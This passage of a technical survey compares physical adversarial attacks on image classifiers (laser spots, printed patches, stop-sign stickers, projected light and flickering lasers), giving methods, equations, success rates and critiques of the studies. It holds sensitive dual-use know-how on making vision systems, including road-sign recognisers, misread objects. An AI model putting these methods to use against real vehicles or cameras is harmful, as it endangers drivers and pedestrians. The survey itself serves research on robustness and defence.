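The strongest argument for laser spots is that they need to be visible only briefly. But the attacker has to switch on all ten pointers to aim them, and ten tripods beside a road would attract attention even with the lasers off. Ten bright green dots on a stop sign also don't look especially natural.

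No published study appears to have asked people whether they notice adversarial laser spots. Hu and Shi, and Hu and Tiliwalidi, assert that observers struggle to tell their artificial light from natural light, but both papers offer only sample photographs as evidence.

Tests of other attacks give good reason to want more evidence than that. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed 346 people real ImageNet photographs and images from six attacks that recolour or partly regenerate a photograph. Each person rated 50 real and 50 modified images from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible only if the average ratings of its images and the real ones differed by no more than 0.2. None of the six came close, although earlier work had described such attacks as imperceptible.

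The least noticeable attack fooled the classifier only 8.1% of the time, and its images had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same test. The most effective attack fooled it 92.2% of the time, and its images averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03 for the real photographs. The viewers knew that some images were modified and had practised spotting them, so a driver passing a sign would notice less. The classifier had also been trained to resist pixel noise, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes.

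Software isn't yet a good substitute for human viewers. A set of automatic quality measures gave its best overall score to the attack that people found most obvious. GPT-4o did better, but it recognised only 29% of the images from the least noticeable attack as modified.

A proper test of laser spots would be cheap. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one of their studies at about £215. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) offers another useful design. Its participants saw each photograph clean and with noise of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and had to say whether someone had altered it. Replacing the noise with 5, 10, 15 and 35 spots would directly test the claim about AdvLS.

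### What each attack needs

| | PGD | Square Attack | One-pixel attack | AdvLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Image file | Image file | Image file | Image file in simulation, line of sight with lasers |
| Information | Weights and gradients | Confidence scores | Confidence scores | Confidence scores |
| Free numbers | 150,528 | Up to 150,528 | 5 | 50–250 simulated, 20 with lasers |
| Can aim for a chosen label | Yes | Yes | Yes, on small images | Not tested |
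| Success on ImageNet | 92.87% (ResNet50) | Almost 100% (ResNet-50) | 16.04% (AlexNet) | 75.8–87.7% (ResNet50) |
| Average search | 10 gradient steps | 73 queries | 25,600 queries | 143–241 queries |

AdvLS has few parameters to adjust, so its search has less control over the classifier than a search over pixel perturbations, but someone can reproduce 20 coordinates by hand.

It probably also makes targeted attacks hard. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a completely black image and changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, keeping each change that raised the score for a chosen label. With up to 50,000 queries per label, they made ResNet-50 give the chosen label for 96% of the 1,000 classes, after changing a median of only 1.25% of the pixels. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, gave every chosen label. Changing a small area can therefore be enough to control a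 network's output if the attacker controls every pixel in that area. But a black image contains no quail to compete with the new label, and laser spots give the attacker far less control than hundreds of separate pixels.

Pixel noise is hard to preserve outside the computer. Huang and colleagues point out that even saving the file can weaken it, because an attack may compute fractional colour values that the image format rounds to whole steps. A camera adds blur, noise and its own colour correction, all of which can be stronger than a change of two steps. The attacker would also have to put the pattern on a real object first, and paint and stickers are too coarse for that. However, Hu and colleagues cite earlier work by Kurakin and others in which many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being photographed with a phone. AdvLS avoids most of these problems by using a pattern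 simple and bright enough for a camera to record easily.

### Training against small changes

The usual protection against pixel noise is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images with their correct labels. For ImageNet, the standard limit is an $L_\infty$ change of 4/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 30 such networks from RobustBench, a public ranking. On average, they classified 73.12% of photographs correctly when clean and 46.69% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Square Attack. The best network reached 78.80% and 62.12%, so the attacks succeeded on about 21% of the photographs it classified correctly when clean. That network dates from 2024, and the ranking has no newer entries.

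The choice of attack affects these figures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, one wide ResNet correctly classified 48.4% of photographs under 100 steps of PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

None of these percentages applies to laser spots. A disc that shifts a colour channel by half its range changes it by about 32 times the limit of 4/255, so the training never covered anything like it. A network might learn to ignore small changes without learning to ignore large ones. For example, if it rounded every pixel of a black-and-white digit to pure black or white, faint noise would have no effect, but a pixel that changed by more than half the range would still flip.

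Andriushchenko and colleagues found a failure of this sort in digit-reading networks trained against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. Square Attack left accuracy at 88.25% when it stayed within that limit, but reduced it to 2.4% when it could concentrate its changes under an $L_2$ limit of 2.5. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ size of 8.4, so the networks failed on a smaller change than the one they withstood. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) makes the same point about single-pixel changes, which a network that is weak against ordinary noise may resist, and vice versa.

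ImageNet networks can fail in a similar way. Fazlija and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 that was most robust to noise of 4/255 on RobustBench, and recolouring parts of the photograph still fooled it 92.2% of the time. The other five attacks succeeded on between 8.1% and 45.2% of images, so the training may well help against some large changes. Whether it helps against laser spots is unknown, because Hu and colleagues tested only networks with ordinary training.

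## How do laser spots compare with printed adversarial patches?

A printed patch is usually the more powerful attack. It can make a classifier give a label the attacker chooses, it can work in scenes its maker never saw, and it keeps working after the attacker has left. But an attacker can project laser spots without touching the object, and the spots vanish when the lasers are switched off. Both attacks make large changes to a small part of the picture, so they have more in common with each other than with faint pixel noise.

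### How to make a patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the basic method. The attacker chooses a label, such as "toaster", and pastes a pattern into a photograph. A program then uses gradients to adjust the pattern's pixels until the classifier gives that label. A pattern made for a single photograph would probably fail as soon as someone moved the camera, so the program uses many photographs and pastes the pattern into them at random positions, sizes and angles. It looks for the pattern that works best on average:

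$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the photograph $x$ at the location $l$, after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation. $P$ is the confidence score for the chosen label $\hat y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations.

The logarithm penalizes very low scores heavily, so the program favors patterns that avoid them. Suppose one pattern scores 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, and another scores 0.50 from both. Both average 0.50, but their average logarithms are −2.31 and −0.69, so the program selects the second.

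Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the averaging in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and called it expectation over transformation. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that Inception v3 would give them randomly chosen labels, and tested each one under 1,000 random changes in size, angle, position, brightness and noise. On average, the model gave an image its chosen label 96.4% of the time.

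For physical objects, Athalye and colleagues also averaged over changes in lighting and the colour errors of a 3D printer. They printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it from different angles. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and gave another wrong label in 16. It labelled a printed baseball "espresso", the chosen label, in 59 photographs and gave another wrong label in 31. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. They note that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

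### The toaster

Brown and colleagues trained one toaster patch against five ImageNet models at once, including ResNet50. They tested each size of patch at random positions on 400 photographs. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the models much less often.

In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch", VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. Placing a printed patch on the table near the banana changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This is a single scene, and the paper gives no success rate for the printed patch. The patch also had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The paper suggests that the effect may have been limited because the patch wasn't restricted to colours that a printer can reproduce.

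"Adversarial Patch" argues that a network learns to pick out the most prominent item in an ImageNet photograph, because the photograph may show several things but has only one correct label. The attack would then work because the toaster patch is more prominent to the network than any real object, which would also explain why the patch doesn't need to cover the banana.

### Stickers on a stop sign

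Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on the object itself. Their method, RP2, solves

$$\arg\min_\delta\ \lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The mask $M$ confines the change in colour, $\delta$, to the places where the stickers will go. $T_i$ tilts and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph $x_i$, and $J$ is the loss for the chosen label $y^*$. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalises large changes. NPS is a penalty for unprintable colours. For each colour in the stickers, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can make, so the penalty for that colour is zero if the printer can match it exactly.

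To decide where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first let the change spread over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered where the classifier was weakest. The photographs $x_i$ included real pictures of the sign, taken from different distances and angles, and artificially altered ones.

They tested the stickers on two small networks that they had trained on American and German road signs, and on Inception v3:

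| Object | Classifier | Chosen label | Still photographs | Video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Microwave | Inception v3 | Phone | 9 of 10 | – |
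| Coffee mug | Inception v3 | Cash machine | 10 of 14 | – |

The still photographs of the stop sign were taken from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier recognised the same object without stickers from the same position. The outdoor tests of AdvLS lacked this control, so these results are easier to trust, although 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45°, the top class, "speed limit 45", scored 0.37 and the runner-up scored 0.31.

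The tests favoured the attacker in other ways. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers, and the American one had only 17 labels. They also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the share of pictures given the chosen label fell to 70% for the American network and 60% for the German one. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that object detectors, which have to locate the sign in the picture, resisted the original stickers. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version fooled them.

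### Smaller and fainter patches

The toaster patch has to be large because it must work in any scene. An attacker who fits the patch to one photograph, as AdvLS does with its spots, can use a much smaller one. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, did this using only confidence scores. They compared plain rectangles with squares cut from a library of 30 textures for each ImageNet label, and used reinforcement learning to choose where to put them. These are their simulated results for ResNet50, which classified 72.8% of the clean photographs correctly:

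| Patch | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Area covered | Queries | Success with a chosen label | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles | 0.0% | 6.57% | 9,659 | – | – |
| Coloured rectangles | 0.0% | 5.41% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.45% |
| Small textured squares | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 | 97.6% | 7.80% |

The textured squares fooled ResNet50 on more than 99% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, compared with 75.8% to 87.7% for AdvLS. The squares needed four to seven times as many queries, so a longer search may account for part of the difference. The area covered by the spots is unknown, but thirty discs with a radius of 5 pixels would cover 4.7% of the picture, more than the textured squares did.

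The grey rectangles add no colour or texture that could suggest another object, yet a few well-placed ones were enough to make ResNet50 misclassify images. If laser spots are large and bright enough to wipe out detail, hiding parts of the object could explain more of their success than the evidence from thin lines suggests.

Patches have since become harder to see. *IAP* (2025) describes nearly invisible ones, tested on ResNet-50, VGG16 and a small Swin Transformer. One version was a disc 84 pixels across, covering 11% of the image. The physical test used only five classes of object and counted any wrong label as a success. Research on patches was still active in October 2026, when *MRCert* (2026) proposed a way to certify a classifier's answers on images that contain one.

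### Contact, time and aim

An attacker has to walk up to a road sign to put a sticker on it, but can point a laser at it from tens of metres away. This advantage is smaller over patches like the toaster, which only have to be somewhere in view. *Adversarial camera stickers* also avoids touching the object, by putting a dotted sticker on the camera lens, but this requires access to the camera.

Hu and colleagues criticize patches for staying on the object, where people can find them. This is a fair criticism if the attacker wants to fool one camera once and leave no evidence. But permanence is also the patch's main advantage, because a sticker can mislead passing cars for weeks with nobody present, while a laser attack requires someone to set up and aim ten pointers and stay nearby. Patches are also easier to share, since anyone with the file can print a copy. Brown and colleagues included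 theirs in their paper for readers to try.

Hu and colleagues also cite avoiding the loss of quality from printing as an advantage of AdvLS. AdvLS does avoid this loss, but it introduces aiming errors, which are probably harder to control. An attacker can print a patch, compare its colours with the file and correct them before going near the target. Copies from the same printer will have roughly the same errors, but laser aiming errors differ every time someone sets up the tripods.

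Expectation over transformation could make laser spots more tolerant of such errors. The genetic algorithm would judge each group of spots by its average effect over $k$ photographs of the object, with the spots slightly out of place in each:

$$\arg\min_{G_\theta}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_Y\big(S(X_i,\, G_\theta + \eta_i)\big)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is a random shift in the positions of the spots. This takes $k$ queries per arrangement instead of one. The average AdvLS search with green spots tests 143 arrangements, which would take 1,430 queries with $k = 10$. The search would probably have to test more arrangements, because fewer would pass. This is practical for an attacker who has a copy of the model, but much less so for one who has to query somebody else's.

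### Any scene and any label?

A patch can work in scenes that weren't part of its training, while AdvLS searches for new spots for every photograph. A light attack can also use one pattern for every photograph. The fixed laser beam that Duan and colleagues tested had a 58.9% success rate without any search, and an attacker could look for a fixed group of spots to use in the same way. Those spots would only have to produce some wrong label, though, which is much easier than getting every scene labelled "toaster", as the patch is meant to do.

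Patches don't always work on other models either. Yang and colleagues note that, in the original toaster tests, patches trained on four networks didn't reliably fool a fifth unless they covered at least 10% of the image.

The clearest advantage of patches is that they can make a classifier give a label the attacker chooses. In Yang and colleagues' tests, textured squares produced the chosen label almost every time, while plain coloured rectangles did so for only about a quarter of the photographs, despite covering more than twice the area. The researchers argue that plain patches remove information but add too little to suggest a particular object. Laser spots are also plain. Many together might form a crude texture, but Hu and colleagues didn't try to produce a chosen label.

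Attacks that use other kinds of light also struggle to produce a chosen label. Wang and colleagues tried to do so with one coloured shape and succeeded on only 17.8% to 22.7% of images. Their target was the next label in ImageNet's list, which often names something similar, so a randomly chosen label would probably be harder to produce.

### Reflected light against two patch attacks

Wang and colleagues' *RFLA* comes closest to directly testing light against patches, though it uses large shapes of light instead of laser spots. The attacker uses a mirror to reflect sunlight or a torch beam onto the object. A sheet of transparent plastic colours the light, and a paper cut-out shapes it.

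In simulation, a program first picks a circle. It places a corner on the circle at some angle, adds another directly opposite, and repeats this at other angles to make a triangle, rectangle, pentagon or hexagon. The program uses particle swarm optimisation to adjust the circle's position and radius, the angles, the colour and the opacity. This method starts with many candidate settings. Each candidate moves partly towards the best settings it has found and partly towards the best that any candidate has found.

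Wang and colleagues ran two patch attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images. TPA is the textured attack by Yang and colleagues, and DAPatch optimises a patch's outline along with its pattern. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

| Attack | ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ResNeXt50 | WideResNet50 | SqueezeNet | Largest possible area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | 66.1 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 44.6 | not reported |
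| DAPatch | 74.3 | 71.6 | 79.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 56.0 | not reported |
| Light, triangle | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 16% |
| Light, rectangle | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 32% |
| Light, pentagon | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 36% |
| Light, hexagon | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 42% |

The last column is a geometric calculation based on the radius limit in the appendix to Wang and colleagues' preprint, 0.4 times the image's shorter side. Their description of the method allows slightly more, up to half. At the 0.4 limit, the largest triangle covers $r^2 = 0.16$ of a square image and the largest hexagon $2.6\,r^2 \approx 0.42$. They don't report the areas that the attacks covered, but they acknowledge that their shapes affect more of the image than the patches do. The light is also translucent, while a patch hides whatever is under it.

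The table doesn't show that light is a better attack than a patch, because TPA did far worse here than in Yang and colleagues' own tests, where it left ResNeXt50 with an accuracy of less than 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that TPA may need two or more patches, covering 8% of the image, to do well. Yang and colleagues report an average coverage of about 5%, so a larger area may not fully explain the difference.

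The size of the shapes probably matters more than whether they are made of light. In a separate test, white triangles with random positions and shapes fooled ResNet50 on 79.2% of images, and they beat the reported rates of both patch attacks on all six classifiers. On 200 stop signs, the success rate against one road-sign network rose from 68.5% with triangles to 97.5% with hexagons, which Wang and colleagues say may be because hexagons cover a larger area.

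The lead also mostly disappears when other models classify the images. Images made to fool ResNet50 fooled the other five classifiers 45.7% of the time with TPA, 46.1% with DAPatch, 34.7% with triangles of light and 47.1% with hexagons.

Wang and colleagues didn't print the patches, so there is no physical comparison. To test their own attack, they printed six images that ResNet50 still classified correctly after printing, shone rectangles of light in eight colours on them and photographed them from 2 metres away. The attack succeeded in 39 of 48 photographs with sunlight and 42 of 48 with a torch.

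None of these studies measures laser spots and patches on the same images. Hu and colleagues put AdvLS next to RP2 in one figure and call their own attack much more covert, but they give no numbers. A fair test would run AdvLS and TPA on the same photographs with equal limits on area and queries, then try both kinds of attack on a real sign.

### A patch that a laser switches on

An attacker can also combine lasers and printed patches. *L-HAWK*, a February 2025 security conference paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues, describes a printed patch that does nothing until a laser shines into the camera. They chose this design because an ordinary patch affects every passing car, so a car the attacker isn't targeting may detect it.

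The laser relies on the way most digital cameras read their sensors, one row after another. If it flashes in time with this process, it lights up only some of the rows, and a coloured stripe appears across the picture. Liu and colleagues design the patch $\delta$ and the stripe $t$ together:

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \alpha\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(x, \delta, t) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{benign}}(x, \delta)$$

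The first term is small when the patch and stripe together produce the chosen label, and the second is small when the patch alone changes nothing. Other terms penalise unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes. The program improves the patch for a range of stripes, then improves the stripe for that patch, and repeats.

In simulation, the attack succeeded 83.1% of the time across eight ImageNet classifiers. It counted as a success if the classifier gave the chosen label with the stripe and a normal answer without it. The patch was 48 pixels wide and covered 4.6% of the picture, but the stripe that fell across it covered 22%, including the patch. Liu and colleagues measured the scattered light in real camera frames and included it in the training, which raised the success rate against ResNet-50 from 62.3% to 85%.

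The laser's role is much simpler here than in AdvLS, because it provides only one stripe and the printed pattern supplies the detail needed for a particular label. However, the attacker loses the main advantage of laser spots, since someone has to put up the patch beforehand and then shine the beam into a camera.

Liu and colleagues ran physical tests on classifiers only indoors, where all three networks they tried classified a computer mouse beside the patch as a "traffic light". They suggest that the green stripe itself looks like a traffic light, so a test of the mouse and the stripe without the patch would be useful.

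Their outdoor tests targeted object detectors, using a patch 60 cm wide and a laser 50 metres from a car. At 5 km/h, the attack hid an object or made a false one appear with an average success rate of 91.9%, but this counts only the best 50 consecutive frames of about 300. In a test at 50 km/h that counted every usable frame, the attack hid the object in 21 of 25 frames, created a false one in 13 and changed an object's label in 8. Three patch-detection programs detected the patch less than 5% of the time with the laser off and at least 99% of the time with it on.

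## How do laser spots compare with other attacks that use light?

Several simpler light attacks fool ResNet50 at least as often as AdvLS does in simulation, even though some use only one beam or one coloured triangle. Unlike laser spots, projectors can cast a faint pattern over a whole object and sometimes make the classifier output a label the attacker chose. But the strongest projector attacks need the classifier's weights and a long calibration at the scene.

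### A projector and ten toys

Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, ran an early test in an office with a projector and a web camera. They stuck a printed photograph of a horse to the wall and projected a black grid of 32 by 32 squares onto it, with one square coloured. Differential evolution, the search method used in the one-pixel attack, chose the square's position and colour, which are the same five numbers that define a laser spot.

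They projected, photographed and classified every candidate, so their search used real light from the start, unlike the search in AdvLS. Their attack lowered the "horse" score from 98% to 22% on a ResNet38 classifier with only ten labels. For a toy car, the "automobile" score fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" became the top label with 57%.

Nichols and Jasper then ran the kind of control that the AdvLS tests lack. They photographed ten toys, one for each label, in four kinds of light: room light, plain white projector light, white light with a randomly placed square, and white light with a square chosen by the search. The car, bird, horse and ship kept scores of about 1 throughout. These are the average scores for the correct label of the other six:

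| Toy | Room light | White light | Random square | Searched square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

Plain white light accounted for most of the effect. The last column somewhat understates the search's effectiveness, because it averages all 200 candidates, while an attacker would use only the best. For the deer, the lowest score was 0.144 with the search and 0.327 among 20 random squares. For the dog, the lowest scores were almost equal, at 0.123 and 0.136, although the search involved ten times as many tries.

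If AdvLS works the same way, ten lasers aimed anywhere on a stop sign might fool ResNet50 nearly as often as ten carefully aimed ones. Nichols and Jasper also found that the classifier's scores varied a lot with a toy's distance and angle, even without an attack. Before adding any light, they moved each toy around until the classifier recognised it confidently.

### One laser beam

AdvLB replaces the projector with a laser pointer. Duan and colleagues describe a beam with five numbers:

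$$\theta = (\lambda, r, b, w, \alpha)$$

The beam's wavelength $\lambda$ lies between 380 and 750 nanometres, and the program converts it to a colour. The beam follows the line $y = x\tan r + b$, where $r$ is its angle and $b$ is its intercept, and has width $w$ and intensity $\alpha$. The program makes the beam fade with the square of the distance, which suits a bare bulb better than a laser, because a laser beam stays narrow over a long distance. The program then adds the light to the photograph and clips the result to the valid range.

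The search starts with a random beam. It then picks one property at random and changes it by a step $s$ along the direction $q$, trying both $\theta + sq$ and $\theta - sq$. If either beam lowers the score for the correct label, the program keeps it and continues from there. This greedy search gets stuck when every small step makes the beam worse, so the program starts again with a new random beam. The success rate was 72.8% with one start and 95.1% with 200.

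The published pseudocode may waste some of these restarts because it never resets the best score so far. A new beam can't start improving until it beats the best beam from all earlier starts, so the search misses good beams that it could have reached in ten small steps from a mediocre starting point. The code that produced the results may not work this way.

Duan and colleagues tested blue, green and red laser pointers indoors on a banana, a conch and a stop sign, and report a success rate of 100%. The three highest-scoring labels were similar for the simulated and real beams, although the red beam was harder to photograph. Outdoors, the success rate on a stop sign was 77.43%. They don't report the number of photographs, but it takes at least 226 to get this percentage (175 successes), so the outdoor test was probably at least twice as large as the one for AdvLS.

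AdvLB is much easier to set up than AdvLS because it needs one laser pointer instead of ten. But a pointer aimed straight at a sign makes a spot, not the line that AdvLB relies on. A line normally shows up on camera only if the beam skims a surface or if dust or mist scatters some of its light, and this scattered light is faint and shows up best in the dark. Duan and colleagues present AdvLB mainly as a threat in poor light.

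### Does one fixed beam really work 58.93% of the time?

Duan and colleagues also tested beams that they hadn't fitted to any particular photograph. They drew a beam 20 pixels wide at 45° across every picture and changed only its wavelength:

| Wavelength | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 380 nm | 34.03% |
| 480 nm | 48.01% |
| 580 nm | 58.93% |
| 680 nm | 44.10% |

The test may have counted photographs that ResNet50 got wrong without any beam. For their main test and their test of the beam's position, Duan and colleagues write that they used correctly classified photographs. For this one, they mention only 1,000 "randomly collected" images. Their ResNet50 misclassified 21.81% of clean photographs. If mistakes like these counted as successes, the share of originally correct photographs that the best beam spoiled was roughly

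$$\frac{0.5893 - 0.2181}{1 - 0.2181} \approx 47\%$$

The correction matters even more for thin beams. In a related test, it would lower the reported success rate of a one-pixel-wide beam from 30.80% to about 11%.

It is unclear which photographs the percentages are based on. They can't be shares of 1,000 photographs, because 58.93% would be 589.3 photographs. A smaller set is also ruled out, because no single total below 1,000 gives both 48.01% and 44.10%. Either the sample was larger or the rates are averages of some kind.

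Duan and colleagues chose the beam's angle, position and width because these had worked well in earlier experiments, so the beam was partly the result of a search. Even so, a 47% success rate with one query per photograph would be high, and nobody has published a similar test for a fixed group of laser spots.

### Neon discs, triangles and coloured floodlight

Three other attacks by AdvLS's first author, Chengyin Hu, also use simple shapes. The most similar is *Adversarial Neon Beam*, or AdvNB, which also projects discs. In simulation, it fooled ResNet50 on 84.4% of photographs with 20 discs, using 189.7 queries on average. Each disc had a radius of 20 pixels, so together they could cover half of a 224 by 224 image.

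The other attack's most common wrong labels included "shower curtain" and "mosquito net", whereas "hair slide" and "joystick" were common with laser spots. If particular labels resembled discs of light in general, the two lists should be more alike. The difference suggests that the discs' size and strength affect which wrong label the classifier outputs.

For the physical attack, AdvNB builds its pattern one disc at a time. The program tries many random discs, keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and then searches for the next. It has fewer choices to make at once than if it arranged ten spots together, but the first disc may not work well with the second. Using at most four lamps, the researchers report success rates of 100% from the front and at 30° to the side, but only 33.3% at 45°. AdvLS also did much worse at 45°.

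*Adversarial Catoptric Light*, or AdvCL, shines a coloured triangle onto the object. At the intensity Hu and Shi chose for their physical tests, it succeeded on 87.9% of simulated photographs, compared with 79.9% for randomly placed triangles. With real light outdoors, it succeeded in 83.5% of 103 cases.

One of Hu and Shi's simulated tests casts doubt on whether their program simulates light. They tried 27 colours, and even the least effective, black, had a success rate of 73.9%. Adding black to a photograph changes nothing, so the program must have blended the triangle with the picture and darkened what was underneath, which no lamp can do. The best colour, magenta, reached 96.60%, so much of the effect in simulation may come from covering part of the picture. If AdvLS also blends its spots with the photograph, it has the same problem.

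In *Adversarial Color Projection* (AdvCP), Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) use a projector to shine coloured light on objects. The simulated attack colours a four-sided area, but the physical one covers the whole object with a single colour, so the attacker chooses only that colour and its intensity. A lamp with a coloured filter could do much the same. The program searches with particle swarm optimisation, using the model's scores. It averages each score over random changes in brightness, position and colour, which the AdvLS search doesn't do. The abstract reports success rates of 97.60% in simulation, 100% indoors and 82.14% outdoors.

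The samples may be too small to rank these attacks by physical success rate, although the rates appear to show steady progress over AdvLB's 77.43%. AdvCP's 82.14% could be 23 of 28 photographs, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 64% to 92%. AdvNB's overall physical rate of 81.82% could be as few as 9 of 11, though the real counts for both attacks may be multiples of these.

### Projecting a whole pattern

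Projector attacks can adjust far more values than laser spot attacks. The most recent projector attack uses an 800 by 800 pattern with 1.92 million colour values, compared with 20 coordinates for ten green laser spots.

The first difficulty is that the camera doesn't record the pattern as the attacker drew it. OPAD, the projector attack in *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), deals with this by including the projector and the surface in its calculations. By its projector equation, $g = Vz + b$, an attacker who wants to change the recorded colour by $r$ has to change the light by

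$$\Delta z = V^{-1} r$$

If a pale surface returns 80% of the projected light to the camera, changing one recorded colour channel by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 requires a change of 0.125 at the projector. If a dark surface returns 10%, the same recorded change requires the projector's full range. Dark objects are therefore difficult targets. The same limit applies to lasers, though a narrow laser spot can be much brighter than a projector's image.

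SPAA, which Huang and Ling published in 2022, replaces this formula with a neural network trained on example projections to predict how the scene will look on camera. The attacker can then compute gradients through both this network and the classifier. Each pattern targets one classifier and one camera position.

*CAPAA* (2025) extends this method to several classifiers at once. Its program adds up the correct label's raw scores from ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3 and changes the pattern to lower the total. When the attack succeeds in the simulation and the change in colour is large enough to notice, the program makes the pattern fainter instead. It also makes smaller changes to parts of the scene that matter little to the classifiers, so that most of the pattern stays on the object, because light on the background may drop out of view when the camera moves.

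The researchers tested ten objects from seven camera positions, including views from 15° and 30° to either side. *CAPAA* reports an average success rate of 82.02%, compared with 64.68% for SPAA. A version without the focus on the object had the same success rate, so the focus made the pattern fainter but no more effective.

The comparison is probably unfair to SPAA. The paper says that the researchers tested each SPAA pattern only on the classifier it was made for, which gives 210 tests at each limit on visibility: ten objects, seven positions and three classifiers. But one of SPAA's reported rates, 68.73%, isn't a whole number of tests out of 210. It does match 433 of 630, the total if the researchers tested every SPAA pattern on all three classifiers. In that case, two thirds of the tests would have used a classifier that the pattern wasn't made for.

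Patterns from *CAPAA*, short for "Classifier-Agnostic Projector-Based Adversarial Attack", worked much less well on classifiers outside the original three. Success rates there ranged from 29.29% on a Swin Transformer to 58.21% on MobileNetV3, only two to four points above SPAA's. The researchers also tested a set of four classifiers that included a plain vision transformer, with a teddy as the only object. They report an average success rate of 93.75% across the four classifiers at the original camera position. The transformer's rate was 75%, or three of four patterns, and it fell to an average of 15% when they varied the camera position.

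### From one viewpoint to many

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, tried to make one pattern work from many directions. Huang also co-authored SPAA and *CAPAA*. The method has three main steps:

1. The attacker photographs the scene from 18 viewpoints while projecting several test patterns.
2. A program builds a three-dimensional model of the scene out of many small, flat, semi-transparent patches. Each has a position, size, colour and roughness, so the program can predict how a new pattern will look from each viewpoint.
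3. Starting from plain grey, the program adjusts the pattern for 30 rounds. In each round, it simulates all 18 views and averages the effect on three classifiers: Inception v3, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt v2.

Building the model took about 15 minutes per scene, and the search took another 30 to 45. The researchers then photographed each of five scenes from 20 new viewpoints:

| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
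|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.33% | 7.22% |
| CAPAA | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA | 74.89% | 32.00% |

SPAA did slightly better than CAPAA here when any wrong label counted as a success. The reported rates are consistent with 300 cases for each visibility limit, the number expected if each SPAA pattern was tested only on the classifier it was made for. This supports the suspicion about the earlier comparison, although the objects, viewpoints and two of the classifiers also differed.

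Patterns optimised for more viewpoints succeeded more often. In a separate test on three new scenes, the success rate was 50.74% with one view, 68.52% with five and 90.93% with all 18. The AdvLS search uses one photograph, which may explain its poor performance at 45°.

VIPA's success rates may include some errors that the projector didn't cause. Han and colleagues define an object's true label as the one a classifier gives from most viewpoints without the attack. If the classifier already gives another label at one of the test viewpoints, that view can count as a successful attack. This affects all three attacks, so it is a bigger problem for the rates than for the ranking of the attacks.

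The projected patterns in *CAPAA* and *VIPA* are much fainter than laser spots. Both papers measure the colour difference between the attacked scene and the same scene under plain grey projector light. The grey light lets a pattern darken some points as well as brighten others, which a laser can't do. But the measurements leave out the change that someone in the room would notice when the projector switches on.

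VIPA also needs the scene to stay still, because even a small movement of the object can ruin the alignment. The researchers often had to start again when this happened. In one scene, the test camera stood only 63 to 75 cm away. AdvLS is cruder, but an attacker can aim laser pointers at a distant road sign without first photographing it from 18 sides.

### Flickering light and the camera's timing

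Some attacks, including L-HAWK, depend on the camera's rolling shutter, which reads the sensor row by row. If row $i$ starts collecting light at time $t_i$ and continues for an exposure time $e$, its brightness depends on

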